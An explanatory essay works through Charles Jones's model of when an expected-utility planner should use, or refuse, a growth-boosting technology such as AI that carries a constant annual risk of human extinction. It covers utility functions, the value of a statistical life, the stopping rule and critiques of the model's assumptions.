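# When an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility should refuse a technology that carries a constant annual risk of catastrophe

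## The decision problem and the terms needed to state it

Existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity, becomes a problem for economics when its source also makes people richer. In the simplest version, a society has a technology that speeds up growth in consumption per person while it runs, but each year of use carries the same probability of ending humanity. The society must choose how many years, if any, to run the technology before switching it off and keeping the gains.

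T is the number of years the technology is used, and g is the growth rate during that time. The annual catastrophe rate, δ (delta), is the constant rate at which using the technology ends the world. The stopping time, T*, is the best choice of T. If T* is zero, the best policy is to refuse the technology. Using the technology for longer makes the world richer if it survives, but makes survival less likely.

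Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, posed this version of the problem about artificial intelligence. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI could take over enough of the work of innovation to raise growth to something like 10% a year, and that it could also kill everyone. He thinks the two possibilities go together, since an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to any technology that raises growth but carries a constant risk of catastrophe.

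According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones started with back-of-the-envelope arithmetic out of curiosity and was surprised by the result. On 26 May 2023 he presented the model at Markus' Academy, the economist Markus Brunnermeier's lecture series at Princeton, and the presentation already included the main numerical results. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the working paper that November, before peer review, and Jones published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in American Economic Review: Insights.

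Jones wanted to see which economic forces decide the matter. He doesn't claim to give an exact answer, because it depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. The 10% growth rate is deliberately generous. American growth has run at about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and in a growth model where new ideas come from researchers, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast. For the annual catastrophe rate, Jones tries 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up". His results therefore show what a certain kind of agent should do at each of those rates, and don't estimate how dangerous AI is.

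### Expected utility

The agent maximises expected utility, which is the standard rule for choosing between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this as a theory of how people should choose. It often fails to predict how they actually choose.

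The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 60%. Taking it leaves the walker dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 in either weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order. But leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as the order of the outcomes.

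Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are therefore arbitrary, and Jones's model relies on being free to choose both.

### Logarithmic utility and its relatives

In Jones's problem the surviving worlds differ in how much people consume, so the gaps depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Daniel Bernoulli addressed this question in 1738 with an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. The buyer gains 1,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli held that a rich man would be sensible to buy the ticket and a pauper would not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone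 who already has many. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, he proposed the natural logarithm as the utility function, u(x) = ln(x).

Under logarithmic utility, someone with 20,000 ducats should refuse the ticket, even though it makes the buyer richer on average. Buying it would leave them with either 31,000 or 11,000 ducats. The average of ln(31,000) and ln(11,000) is 9.82, which is less than ln(20,000), or 9.90. Someone with 200,000 ducats should buy. Someone with exactly 49,500 ducats would be indifferent, because winning multiplies their wealth by 11/9 and losing divides it by 11/9.

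Under logarithmic utility, equal proportional changes in consumption change utility by equal amounts. Doubling a person's consumption adds 0.69 to utility whether the person is poor or rich, and a year of growth at 10% adds 0.1 whether it is the first such year or the fortieth.

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that economists call constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. A single number, relative risk aversion (γ, gamma), separates the members of the family. It measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. In the form that Jones uses, the utility of consuming an amount c is

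u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is any other number.

The life constant, ū, is there to make being alive better than being dead. "Relative" in the family's name means that risks are measured as shares of what a person has. In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Pratt (1964) considered such proportional risks and connected risk aversion to the premium a person would pay for insurance.

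Whether to buy Bernoulli's ticket also depends on γ. At γ = 0, utility is proportional to money, and anyone who can afford the ticket should buy it. At γ = 1, the logarithmic case, only someone with more than 49,500 ducats should buy it, and at γ = 2 that threshold rises to 99,000.

### A constant annual risk

If each year of use carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving one year is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Jones treats the risk as continuous rather than yearly, so the probability of surviving T years of use at an annual risk δ is e^(−δT), where e is about 2.718. For forty years at 1%, this is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. The cumulative risk, which is the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of use, is therefore 33%. (Yearly steps would give 33.1% instead of 33.0%.) The total is below 40% because each year's 1% risk applies only if the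 world has survived until that year.

| Years of use | Cumulative risk at 1% a year | Cumulative risk at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 40 | 33.0% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 86.5% |

Growth also compounds continuously, so consumption per person rises from c0 to c0 × e^(gT) after T years of use. Forty years of growth at 10% multiplies consumption by e^4, or about 55. The convention matters more here, since annual compounding would give a factor of about 45.

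Engineers use the same survival formula for parts that fail without ageing. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the American standards institute, recommends it for the long middle of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. It is the only survival formula with a constant failure rate. Suppose the world has survived forty years at a constant annual rate of 1%. Its chance of surviving the forty-first is e^(−0.41) divided by e^(−0.40), which is e^(−0.01), the same as its chance of surviving the first. Because the agent knows the rate, forty safe years are no evidence that the next will be safer or that a catastrophe is overdue. An agent who was unsure of the rate would have reason, after a long safe record, to think it low.

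An annual risk differs from a single gamble, and Jones has written about both. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, describes the question in the earlier paper as what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for 10% growth. That question matches the earlier paper's second model, in which society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. The answer is a one-time risk cut-off, the largest single, immediate probability of extinction worth accepting. Under an annual rate, society can also accept a few percentage points of risk for a few years of growth and then stop. Jones uses δ for both the annual rate and the one-time risk.

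### The premises of the simple model

The annual rate appears in Jones's first model, which rests on six premises. He states some and builds the others into the formulas.

1. One planner decides for everybody. The planner adds up the utilities of N people who all consume the same amount, who all gain from growth and who all die in a catastrophe. No rival exists who might run the technology anyway.

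2. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Choosing T = 40 means taking forty years' worth of growth and forty years' worth of danger today, in a single draw. Jones accordingly describes T as the intensity of use, and "forty years" in his results means the equivalent of forty years. Nobody in the model enjoys thirty good years before a catastrophe in the thirty-first.

3. Consumption stays constant afterwards, at whatever level the technology has brought it to. A planner who refuses the technology keeps today's consumption forever. In other words the background growth rate (g0), the growth that happens without the technology, is zero.

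4. Death has utility zero. Taken alone this is harmless, because it only fixes where the scale starts. The substantive question is how far above zero a year of life stands, and the life constant settles that.

5. The planner knows the annual catastrophe rate, and the rate never changes. Actual experts are nowhere near such knowledge. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was either 5% or 10%, depending on how the question ran.

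6. The planner can switch the technology off, and the danger stops when the use stops. Knowing how to build the thing does no harm once nobody is running it.

Together these premises reduce the problem to one line. The planner chooses T to make this product as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of survival and the last is each survivor's yearly utility. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which the planner gives less weight to future utility, and dividing by it turns a constant yearly utility that lasts forever into a single total. N and ρ scale the value of every option by the same amount, so neither can affect the choice. A planner who cares a great deal about the distant future therefore picks the same T as one who hardly cares about it. This is odd for a model of extinction, and it follows from the second and third premises.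 Because everything happens today and nothing changes afterwards, each option gives an expected utility that is the same every year, so discounting doesn't change how the options rank.

With logarithmic utility, and with today's consumption as the unit (so that c0 = 1), the part that matters is shorter still:

e^(−δT) × (ū + gT)

Each further year of use adds the same amount, g, to the utility of those alive and reduces the chance that anyone survives by the same percentage. If g, the growth rate under the technology, is 10%, the annual catastrophe rate is 1% and a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, the planner should use the technology for forty years, accepting a 33% risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the annual catastrophe rate is instead 2%, the planner should never start.

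## The value of a year of life and the zero point of utility

Both the forty-year answer and the refusal assume that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This multiple is v, the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator, u(c), is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with death set at zero. Nobody can observe units of utility, so the denominator converts them into units we can observe. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the utility that one more dollar of consumption would add, so dividing by it converts the year's utility into dollars. Dividing by c as well converts the dollars into years of consumption, which suits this problem because the technology's benefit is also a percentage of consumption.

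For most people v is well above one, because the last dollar they spend matters less to them than the first. Multiplying c by u′(c) values every dollar as if it were the last, while u(c) includes the full value of the dollars that buy food and shelter. Jones likens the difference to consumer surplus, the amount by which a purchase's value to the buyer exceeds its price. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would equal one.

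With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so u′(c) × c is always one and the value of a year equals its utility, v(c) = ū + ln c. For any other relative risk aversion γ, v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

Economists developed this way of valuing life to study health and safety. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, Rosen (1988) worked with the percentage by which utility rises when consumption rises by 1%, which is the inverse of v, and showed that it largely determines what people will pay for a better chance of survival. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) used the same approach and concluded that Americans were being reasonable in spending a growing share of their income on health. In an earlier draft, *The Value of Life and Health Spending*, they explained that extra consumption matters less as people get richer, whereas an extra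 year of life brings as much new enjoyment as the year before it.

### Where the six comes from

Jones takes his figure from the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs.

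Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left at $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. Annual consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times a year's consumption, which Jones rounds to six.

This number determines the life constant, ū. Jones measures consumption in units of today's American average, so today c = 1 and ln c = 0, and logarithmic utility needs ū = 6. With γ = 2, the formula for v at c = 1 becomes ū − 1 = 6, so ū is 7. With γ = 3, it becomes ū − ½ = 6, so ū is 6.5. These values depend on the unit of consumption. An economist who measured consumption in dollars would need ū = −4.6 for logarithmic utility, because ln(40,000) is 10.6, but the planner would make the same choices.

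Official values of a statistical life have risen since Jones chose his. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects growth in prices and real incomes. Academic estimates vary more. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, cite a range of $4 million to $9 million for the United States, from a 2003 survey by Viscusi and Aldy. That range is over twenty years old and in the prices of its time, so dividing it by today's consumption would make v too low.

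Updating only one term of the ratio also distorts it. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the $10 million but puts consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023, which would lower v to 4.5. Using the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, raises it back to 5.9.

A less obvious assumption is that all forty years count equally. If the 40-year-old discounts later years of life at 3% a year, the forty years ahead are worth only about 23 present ones, so the same $10 million implies $429,000 a year and v is 10.7. These differences in v are big enough to change the decision. At 4.5 the planner would use the technology for a few years even if the annual catastrophe rate were 2%, and at 10.7 the planner would refuse it even at 1%. Six is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence doesn't determine v precisely enough to settle the decision at either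 rate.

### Why a logarithmic agent accepts any risk of death

Readers who know the logarithm from betting theory may find it strange that Jones's agent takes a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. The Kelly rule tells a bettor to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. On an even-money bet, the right stake is 20% of the bettor's wealth if the bet wins 60% of the time, and 98% if it wins 99% of the time. The stake never reaches 100% if the bet can lose, because ln 0 is minus infinity and no winnings can make up for even a tiny chance of that. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), harsimony, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, credits the rule with avoiding ruin and with growing wealth faster than every other approach in the long run.

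The bettor and Jones's agent use the same function but value the worst outcome differently. The bettor's worst outcome is zero wealth, so its utility is the logarithm of zero. Jones's agent assigns death a utility of zero directly, rather than calculating it from a level of consumption, and this is six units below the utility of life today. The forty-year policy offers a 67% chance of utility 10 and a 33% chance of utility 0, so its expected utility is 6.7, higher than the 6 the agent gets by refusing.

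Setting the utility of death to zero is harmless if that utility is finite, however low, but not if it is minus infinity. Rosen subtracts the utility of death from the utilities of both life and death, and the gap between them then appears in the life constant. The Kelly bettor and Jones's agent therefore disagree about whether death is a finite loss.

An agent who treats death as an infinite loss must refuse any sum of money for any additional risk of dying. Córdoba and Ripoll point out that if utility is ln c and death counts as zero consumption, the value of a statistical life is infinite. Workers who accept slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay don't behave that way. The assumption also gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity, because everybody runs some risk of death whatever they do, so no option is better than another.

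Treating death as a finite loss also has an uncomfortable consequence. Because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, a large enough gain in consumption can justify any risk short of certain death. Starting from v = 6, the agent would accept a 50% chance of extinction if surviving brought a rise in consumption of more than 403-fold, and a 99% chance if it brought a rise of more than about 10^258-fold. Jones finds it unappealing that, in the limiting case, infinite consumption is worth any risk except certain annihilation.

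Using a logarithm elsewhere in the model doesn't by itself restore the bettor's caution. Motivated by the Kelly rule, harsimony proposed making utility logarithmic in population size. In harsimony's example, the planner would still accept a 36% risk of extinction, because the calculation assigns extinction a utility of zero rather than ln 0.

Rosen had found a similar willingness to gamble with life in a setting with no new technology. He imagined a large group who agree that survivors will share the property of members who die. If 1% of the group die, the survivors' consumption rises by about 1%, so members whose v is below one would want a higher death rate, even though they prefer life to death. With logarithmic utility and ū = 6, v is below one when consumption is below about $270 a year. At $135 a year, each person has a utility of 0.31. A lottery that killed half of them and left the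 rest with $270 would raise their expected utility to 0.5, so they would choose it.

Rosen's group gains 1% of consumption for each 1% risk of death, whereas Jones's technology adds 10% at an annual catastrophe rate of 1%. People therefore don't need to be desperately poor to take Jones's gamble. They will take it if their value of life is below ten.

### The consumption level at which life is worth no more than death

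Jones chose ū to make v correct at one point, the consumption of an average American. The formula then gives a utility for every other level of consumption, and at some low level that utility is zero. Below that level, the formula implies that being alive is worse than being dead. Finding that level is a simple test of whether the curve describes real lives.

In all three of Jones's cases, a year at today's American consumption has a utility of 6, but utility falls at different rates as consumption drops. Under logarithmic utility, each halving of consumption lowers utility by 0.69, so utility reaches zero after nearly nine halvings. With γ = 2, three halvings take it from 6 to 5, then to 3, then to −1. With γ = 3, two halvings take it to 4.5 and then to −1.5.

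| γ | ū | Consumption at which life equals death | Utility of a year at $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $99 a year | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7 | $5,700 a year | −43 |
| 3 | 6.5 | $11,100 a year | −1,244 |

The last column uses Jones's comparison. He puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not much better than what most people had for most of history. A fiftieth of $40,000 is $800. With γ = 2, one year of such a life is bad enough to cancel out seven years of an average American's life, and with γ = 3 it cancels out about 200. These values of γ imply that most people who have ever lived would have been better off dead. The same goes for the average American of 1870, who lived on about an eighteenth of today's income and has a utility of −11 when γ = 2.

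The implication that poor people do not value their lives is implausible, and there is direct evidence against it. Córdoba and Ripoll describe an earlier study by Becker and colleagues that put the zero point at slightly less than one dollar a day. Even that low threshold implied that over a billion people did not value their lives. Yet Indian manufacturing workers in 1990, who earned $778 a year on average, demanded extra pay for dangerous work, and researchers inferred a value of a statistical life of about $1 million from their wages. A misplaced zero point also distorts comparisons between countries. Between 1990 and 2005, Rwanda's life expectancy rose by 16 years and its income per person also rose. The standard model, as Córdoba and Ripoll calibrate it, nevertheless implies that Rwandans became worse off, because extra years of life reduce their welfare in the model.

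Logarithmic utility correctly implies that the Indian workers' lives were worth living, because its zero point of $99 a year, about 27 cents a day, is well below what they had. But for someone on $778 a year, it implies a value of a statistical life of about $64,000, only a small fraction of what the wages suggest.

In Jones's simple model, the curve's failure at $800 a year doesn't matter to a planner who starts at $40,000. Everyone has the same consumption and the technology can only raise it, so the planner never uses the part of the curve below today's level. A defender of γ = 2 can say that the curve is an approximation near American incomes and was never meant to describe extreme poverty. That defence is sound for a country where everyone consumes about $40,000, but it fails for a planner who applies the curve to the actual population of the world, because that planner would count the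 deaths of the poorest people as a benefit of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, an analysis of extinction risk and growth after an AI takeover, avoid the problem by fixing the bottom of the curve. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, C, and write utility as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

which becomes ln C when γ = 1. Utility is zero at subsistence and zero at death, so nobody who has enough to live on would be better off dead. The cost is that they can no longer choose v. Once they have set today's consumption and γ, the formula determines what a year of life is worth.

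Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. Under logarithmic utility, v is then 10.8, not far from Jones's six. With γ = 2, v is about 47,000, so a year of life would be worth 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion at American levels. That is thousands of times what any wage study or government agency has found.

The choice of zero point therefore explains much of the caution in their results at high risk aversion. In their case with 30% growth under AI, 1.75% growth without it and a 3% discount rate, a planner with γ = 2 would accept an immediate extinction risk of only about 0.001%. Resetting v to six alone raises this to about 8%. Under logarithmic utility the same change matters far less, raising the acceptable risk from 45% to 59%.

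The figure of 47,000 is part of the problem, because it would put subsistence below a dollar a year for someone with American consumption. If subsistence is instead $800 a year, a fiftieth of American consumption, then v is 3.9 under logarithmic utility, which is somewhat too low, and 49 with γ = 2, which is still far too high. A curve of this family can put the zero point at $800 and make v six at $40,000 only if γ is about 1.2. Anyone who accepts both values and wants one curve to fit them therefore has to stay fairly close to logarithmic utility.

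### Applying small-risk values to a large risk

Rosen defines the value of a statistical life as the willingness to pay for a small increase in the probability of survival. Using a technology for forty years at a 1% annual risk of death carries a 33% risk of death overall. Data on the small risks that workers face in their jobs may be a poor guide to what anyone would accept in exchange for a risk that large.

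Simple multiplication becomes unreliable for large risks. In his paper on safety spending, Jones notes that a 1% risk multiplied by $10 million is $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. At 33%, the same calculation gives $3.3 million, which hardly anyone could pay. He also shows that an approximation suited to small amounts of spending implies that society should spend 40% of GDP on reducing AI risk, while the full calculation in the same model gives 15.8%.

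In the simple model of the technology, Jones uses the small-risk evidence only to find ū, and then calculates with the whole utility function. Multiplying v by a 33% risk instead would imply that tripling consumption is enough to compensate for the risk. The full calculation requires a 19-fold increase, because each further dollar adds less utility than the last. The planner accepts the risk because forty years of growth at 10% raises consumption 55-fold.

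The remaining assumption, that a 33% risk of death is 3,300 times as bad as a 0.01% risk, must hold for an expected-utility maximiser. *How to value a person's life* explains that expected utility theory makes the badness of a risk to life proportional to the probability of dying. The planner adds these individual losses together, so extinction counts only as the sum of everyone's separate deaths.

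Córdoba and Ripoll think this proportionality misdescribes people's preferences. It implies that a patient values one extra percentage point of survival equally whether the chance of surviving without treatment is 5% or 95%, while people usually value a thing more when they have less of it. They also cite evidence that many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, choose not to take the genetic test for it. Expected-utility theory treats early and late news as equally good when the news changes nothing else. They propose a different theory, in which people can prefer late news and each percentage point of survival becomes more valuable as survival becomes less likely. They returned to this theory in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017).

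If the badness of a risk grows faster than its probability, evidence from tiny risks understates how bad a large risk is, and forty years is too long. Raising v wouldn't fix the error, because no single value would fit both small and large risks. To fix it, the agent would have to stop maximising expected utility.

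## The stopping rule, and why doubling the annual risk can rule out any use

With v at six, the planner can find the stopping time by considering one more year of use at a time. Suppose the technology raises growth to 10% a year and the annual catastrophe rate is 1%. An average American consumes $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth six times that, or $240,000. Using the technology for one year creates a 1% chance of losing that $240,000, an expected loss of $2,400, and raises consumption by 10%, a gain of $4,000. Both recur in every later year, because a catastrophe would take away all the years to come and the extra consumption would last through all of them. The gain is larger, so the planner should start using the technology.

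After forty years of use, consumption is 55 times higher, at about $2.2 million a year. Under logarithmic utility, v has risen from six to ten, so a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, or about $22 million. A 1% chance of losing that year is an expected loss of $218,000, which equals the gain from 10% more consumption. From then on, another year of use would bring a larger expected loss than gain, so the planner stops.

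If the annual catastrophe rate is 2%, the very first year costs $4,800 and still gains only $4,000. The planner never starts.

### The general rule

The same comparison works for any growth rate, annual catastrophe rate and utility function. Expected utility is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT) is consumption after T years of use. One more year lowers the chance of survival by a proportion δ, which costs δ × u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, and each unit added is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). (In calculus, the derivative of expected utility with respect to T is proportional to e^(−δT) × [g × c × u′(c) − δ × u(c)].) More use is therefore an improvement as long as

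δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) turns u(c) into the value of a year of life, v(c):

δ × v(c) < g, or v(c) < g/δ

The ratio on the right is the benefit–cost ratio, the growth gained per unit of annual catastrophe rate. It is ten when the rate is 1% and five when the rate is 2%. The best place to stop is where v(c) has risen to equal this ratio. Economists call this equation a first-order condition. It holds where a small change in either direction no longer helps.

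The condition compares only neighbouring options, so a much longer period of use could in principle be better than both stopping and refusing. This can't happen when γ is 1 or more, because the value of a year of life then rises with consumption. The expected loss from each further year of use keeps rising while the gain stays at g, so expected utility either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the start. A planner who rejects the first year should therefore reject any longer period, however rich the survivors would be. When γ is below 1, the value of a year of life falls as people get richer, and a planner might sensibly refuse a short period of use but accept a very long one.

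The planner should therefore never start using the technology if δ × v0 is at least g, where v0 is the value of a year of life at today's consumption. The refusal threshold is g/v0, which is 10% divided by 6, or 1.67% a year. The utility function affects this threshold only through v0, so logarithmic utility has no special role. In Jones's table for the simple model, the planner refuses at 2% when γ is 1, 2 or 3, because Jones sets v0 to 6 in each case. Below the threshold, γ determines how long the planner uses the technology.

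Surviving for a while would not change the planner's mind either. A planner who has used the technology for twenty years at a 1% annual risk has a v of eight, still below ten, and would choose another twenty years, completing the forty planned at the start. The remaining risk of catastrophe is then 18%, because the planner has already survived the first twenty years.

### Why population size and the discount rate cancel

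Population size, N, and the discount rate, ρ, scale the value of every option equally. Jones writes the condition for further use as

δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) ≤ g × (N/ρ)

with "lost lives" on the left and "extra growth" on the right. N/ρ multiplies both sides, so it drops out.

Tom Houlden, who wrote a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, describes discounting as a scaling factor. A discount rate of 5% makes a permanent stream of utility worth 20 times one year's utility, and a rate of 1% makes it worth 100 times. At 5%, refusing the technology gives each person a total utility of 120, and using it for forty years gives 134. At 1%, the totals are 600 and 670. These are five times as large, but at both rates using the technology gives about 12% more utility than refusing it.

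Population size cancels only because the technology doesn't change it. Houlden also considers a technology that increases the population at a rate n while it runs, perhaps through better medicine. The planner subtracts n from the annual catastrophe rate before applying the rule. If growth is 10%, the annual catastrophe rate is 2% and the population grows by 1% for each year of use, the planner behaves as if the catastrophe rate were 1% and uses the technology for forty years. The chance of catastrophe over those years is still 55%. This planner accepts that risk because new lives count as much as those at risk.

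### The stopping time under logarithmic utility

Under logarithmic utility, each year of use adds g to the value of a year of life, so after T years v is v0 + gT. The planner stops when this equals g/δ. Solving for T gives

T* = 1/δ − v0/g

or zero if the result is negative.

The first term, 1/δ, is the average time the technology would take to cause a catastrophe if nobody ever switched it off, which is 100 years at an annual rate of 1% and 50 years at 2%. The second, v0/g, is the number of years v would take to grow from zero to its present level at growth rate g. At 10% a year, v rises by 0.1 a year and takes 60 years to reach 6.

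Under Jones's logarithmic curve, a life lived on $99 a year is worth nothing to the person living it. A society at that level has a v0 of zero, so it should use the technology for 1/δ years, or 100 years at an annual risk of 1%. After sixty of those years, its consumption would reach $40,000, the current US level. An American planner today is in the same position as that society in its sixtieth year, and so should use the technology for forty more years.

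At a 2% annual risk, the poor society should stop after fifty years, when its consumption reaches about $14,700. Growing from that level to current US consumption would take ten years at 10%, so the formula gives the United States a stopping time of minus ten years. Since the stopping time can't be negative, the best choice for the United States is not to use the technology at all.

| | Annual catastrophe rate of 1% | Annual catastrophe rate of 2% |
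|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a catastrophe, 1/δ | 100 years | 50 years |
| Growth already behind the society, v0/g | 60 years | 60 years |
| Formula for T* | 40 years | −10 years |
| Best policy | Use for 40 years | Never start |
| Rise in consumption | 55-fold | None |
| Cumulative risk | 33% | None |

Markus' Academy (2023), in its notes on Jones's lecture, compares a 55-fold rise to all the growth of the past 2,000 years. American output per person only doubled over the past forty years, according to SIEPR.

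These results have stayed the same across versions of the work. The table in Jones's September 2023 draft matches the one in the November 2023 working paper. When he reviewed the journal article in slides from August 2025, he still gave 33% for logarithmic utility, though he called it a one-time risk. Anyone can reproduce the figures from the formula by assuming a growth rate of 10% and a v0 of six.

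### Why doubling the rate removes more than half the years

Doubling the annual catastrophe rate from 1% to 2% cuts 1/δ from 100 years to 50, while the society's sixty years of past growth stay the same. At 1%, the plan was to use the technology for forty years. Subtracting fifty years from that plan rules out any use, rather than halving it to twenty years as one might expect.

Doubling the annual catastrophe rate also rules out any technology that the planner would otherwise use for v0/g years or less, which is sixty years with these values of g and v0. This covers every initial rate from 0.83% up to the threshold of 1.67%. At an initial rate of 0.5%, the planner would still use the technology after the doubling, but would stop after forty years instead of 140.

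Jones correctly concludes that decisions under logarithmic utility are very sensitive to the size of the risk, but the stopping time shrinks smoothly to zero as the annual catastrophe rate rises towards 1.67%. The change between Jones's two rates looks more abrupt than it is because they lie on either side of that threshold.

| Annual catastrophe rate | Stopping time | Rise in consumption | Cumulative risk |
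|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 1.2 million-fold | 50% |
| 1% | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.25% | 20 years | 7.4-fold | 22% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 1.9-fold | 9.5% |
| 1.67% | None | None | None |
| 2% | None | None | None |

Small changes in the rate still change the stopping time a lot. Raising the rate from 1% to 1.1% shortens the stopping time by nine years, and raising it from 0.5% to 0.6% shortens it by 33 years. Jones made up both of his rates, so we should be no more confident in the forty years than in the 1%.

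Each extra unit of v0, the other input, shortens use by 1/g, or ten years. If Jones had kept 6.25 instead of rounding it to six, the stopping time at a 1% annual risk would be 37.5 years and the refusal threshold would be 1.6%. If a statistical life were worth $8 million instead of $10 million, v0 would be five and the threshold would be exactly 2%. If a life were worth any less than that, the planner would start using even the technology with a 2% annual risk.

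### Why a safer technology leads to more cumulative risk

The last column of the table shows that, unexpectedly, the planner accepts a higher cumulative risk when the annual risk is lower. The planner accepts a cumulative risk of 9.5% at an annual risk of 1.5%, and 50% at an annual risk of 0.5%.

If the annual risk is lower, the planner uses the technology for much longer, much as drivers with safer cars might drive so many more miles that more of them died. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% lengthens use from 40 years to 140. The total risk of catastrophe rises because the number of years increases three and a half times while the risk per year only halves.

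The safer technology still leaves the planner better off. With the annual rate at 0.5%, sticking to forty years would cut the cumulative risk from 33% to 18% and raise expected utility from 6.70 to 8.19. Continuing for another hundred years raises expected utility further, to 9.93, so the planner chooses the extra growth over the lower cumulative risk.

There is a limit to how far this goes. Multiplying the formula for T* by δ gives

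δT* = 1 − δ/(g/v0)

so the cumulative risk depends only on how the annual catastrophe rate compares with the refusal threshold. At 1%, the rate is 60% of the threshold, so δT* is 0.4 and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. As the rate gets closer to zero, δT* gets closer to one, and the cumulative risk approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%. At a rate of 0.01% a year, for example, the planner would use the technology for 9,940 years, with a 63% chance that the world ended at some point. A logarithmic planner who values life above death never chooses a cumulative risk higher than that in this model.

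The ceiling is the probability that a catastrophe happens within 1/δ years, the average time until one occurs. For a very safe technology, 1/δ is thousands of years. The society's sixty years of past growth then hardly matter, so the planner runs the technology for almost 1/δ years.

These very long periods of use are hard to take seriously as advice. A 1.2 million-fold rise in consumption would give every person about $48 billion a year to spend. Under logarithmic utility, going from a 55-fold rise to a 1.2 million-fold rise adds ten units of utility, more than the six units in a year of life today. With γ = 2 it would add only 0.02. Wage studies and safety regulations contain no evidence about what people would risk to go from multimillionaire to multibillionaire, so the claim that safer technologies lead to more cumulative risk depends on logarithmic utility being accurate at levels of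 consumption that hardly anybody has experienced.

### The effect of faster growth

Rearranging the refusal threshold shows that the planner will start using the technology only if it delivers annual growth above δ × v0. If v0 is six, a technology with an annual catastrophe rate of 1% has to deliver growth of more than 6% a year, and one with a rate of 2% has to deliver more than 12%. The planner would refuse a technology that delivered 2% growth, the long-run American rate, at any annual catastrophe rate above 0.33%, even though the alternative in this model is no growth at all.

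Some growth forecasts are well above Jones's 10%. Houlden's summary of Jones mentions a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that tentatively gave a 30% chance of at least ten years of growth above 30% before 2100. In Houlden's example, a technology brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The planner should use it until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's consumption, which takes eighty years under logarithmic utility.

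The table gives the stopping time for several combinations, with the cumulative risk in brackets.

| Growth rate under the technology | 0.5% annual rate | 1% annual rate | 2% annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 years (33%) | None | None |
| 10% | 140 years (50%) | 40 years (33%) | None |
| 20% | 170 years (57%) | 70 years (50%) | 20 years (33%) |
| 30% | 180 years (59%) | 80 years (55%) | 30 years (45%) |

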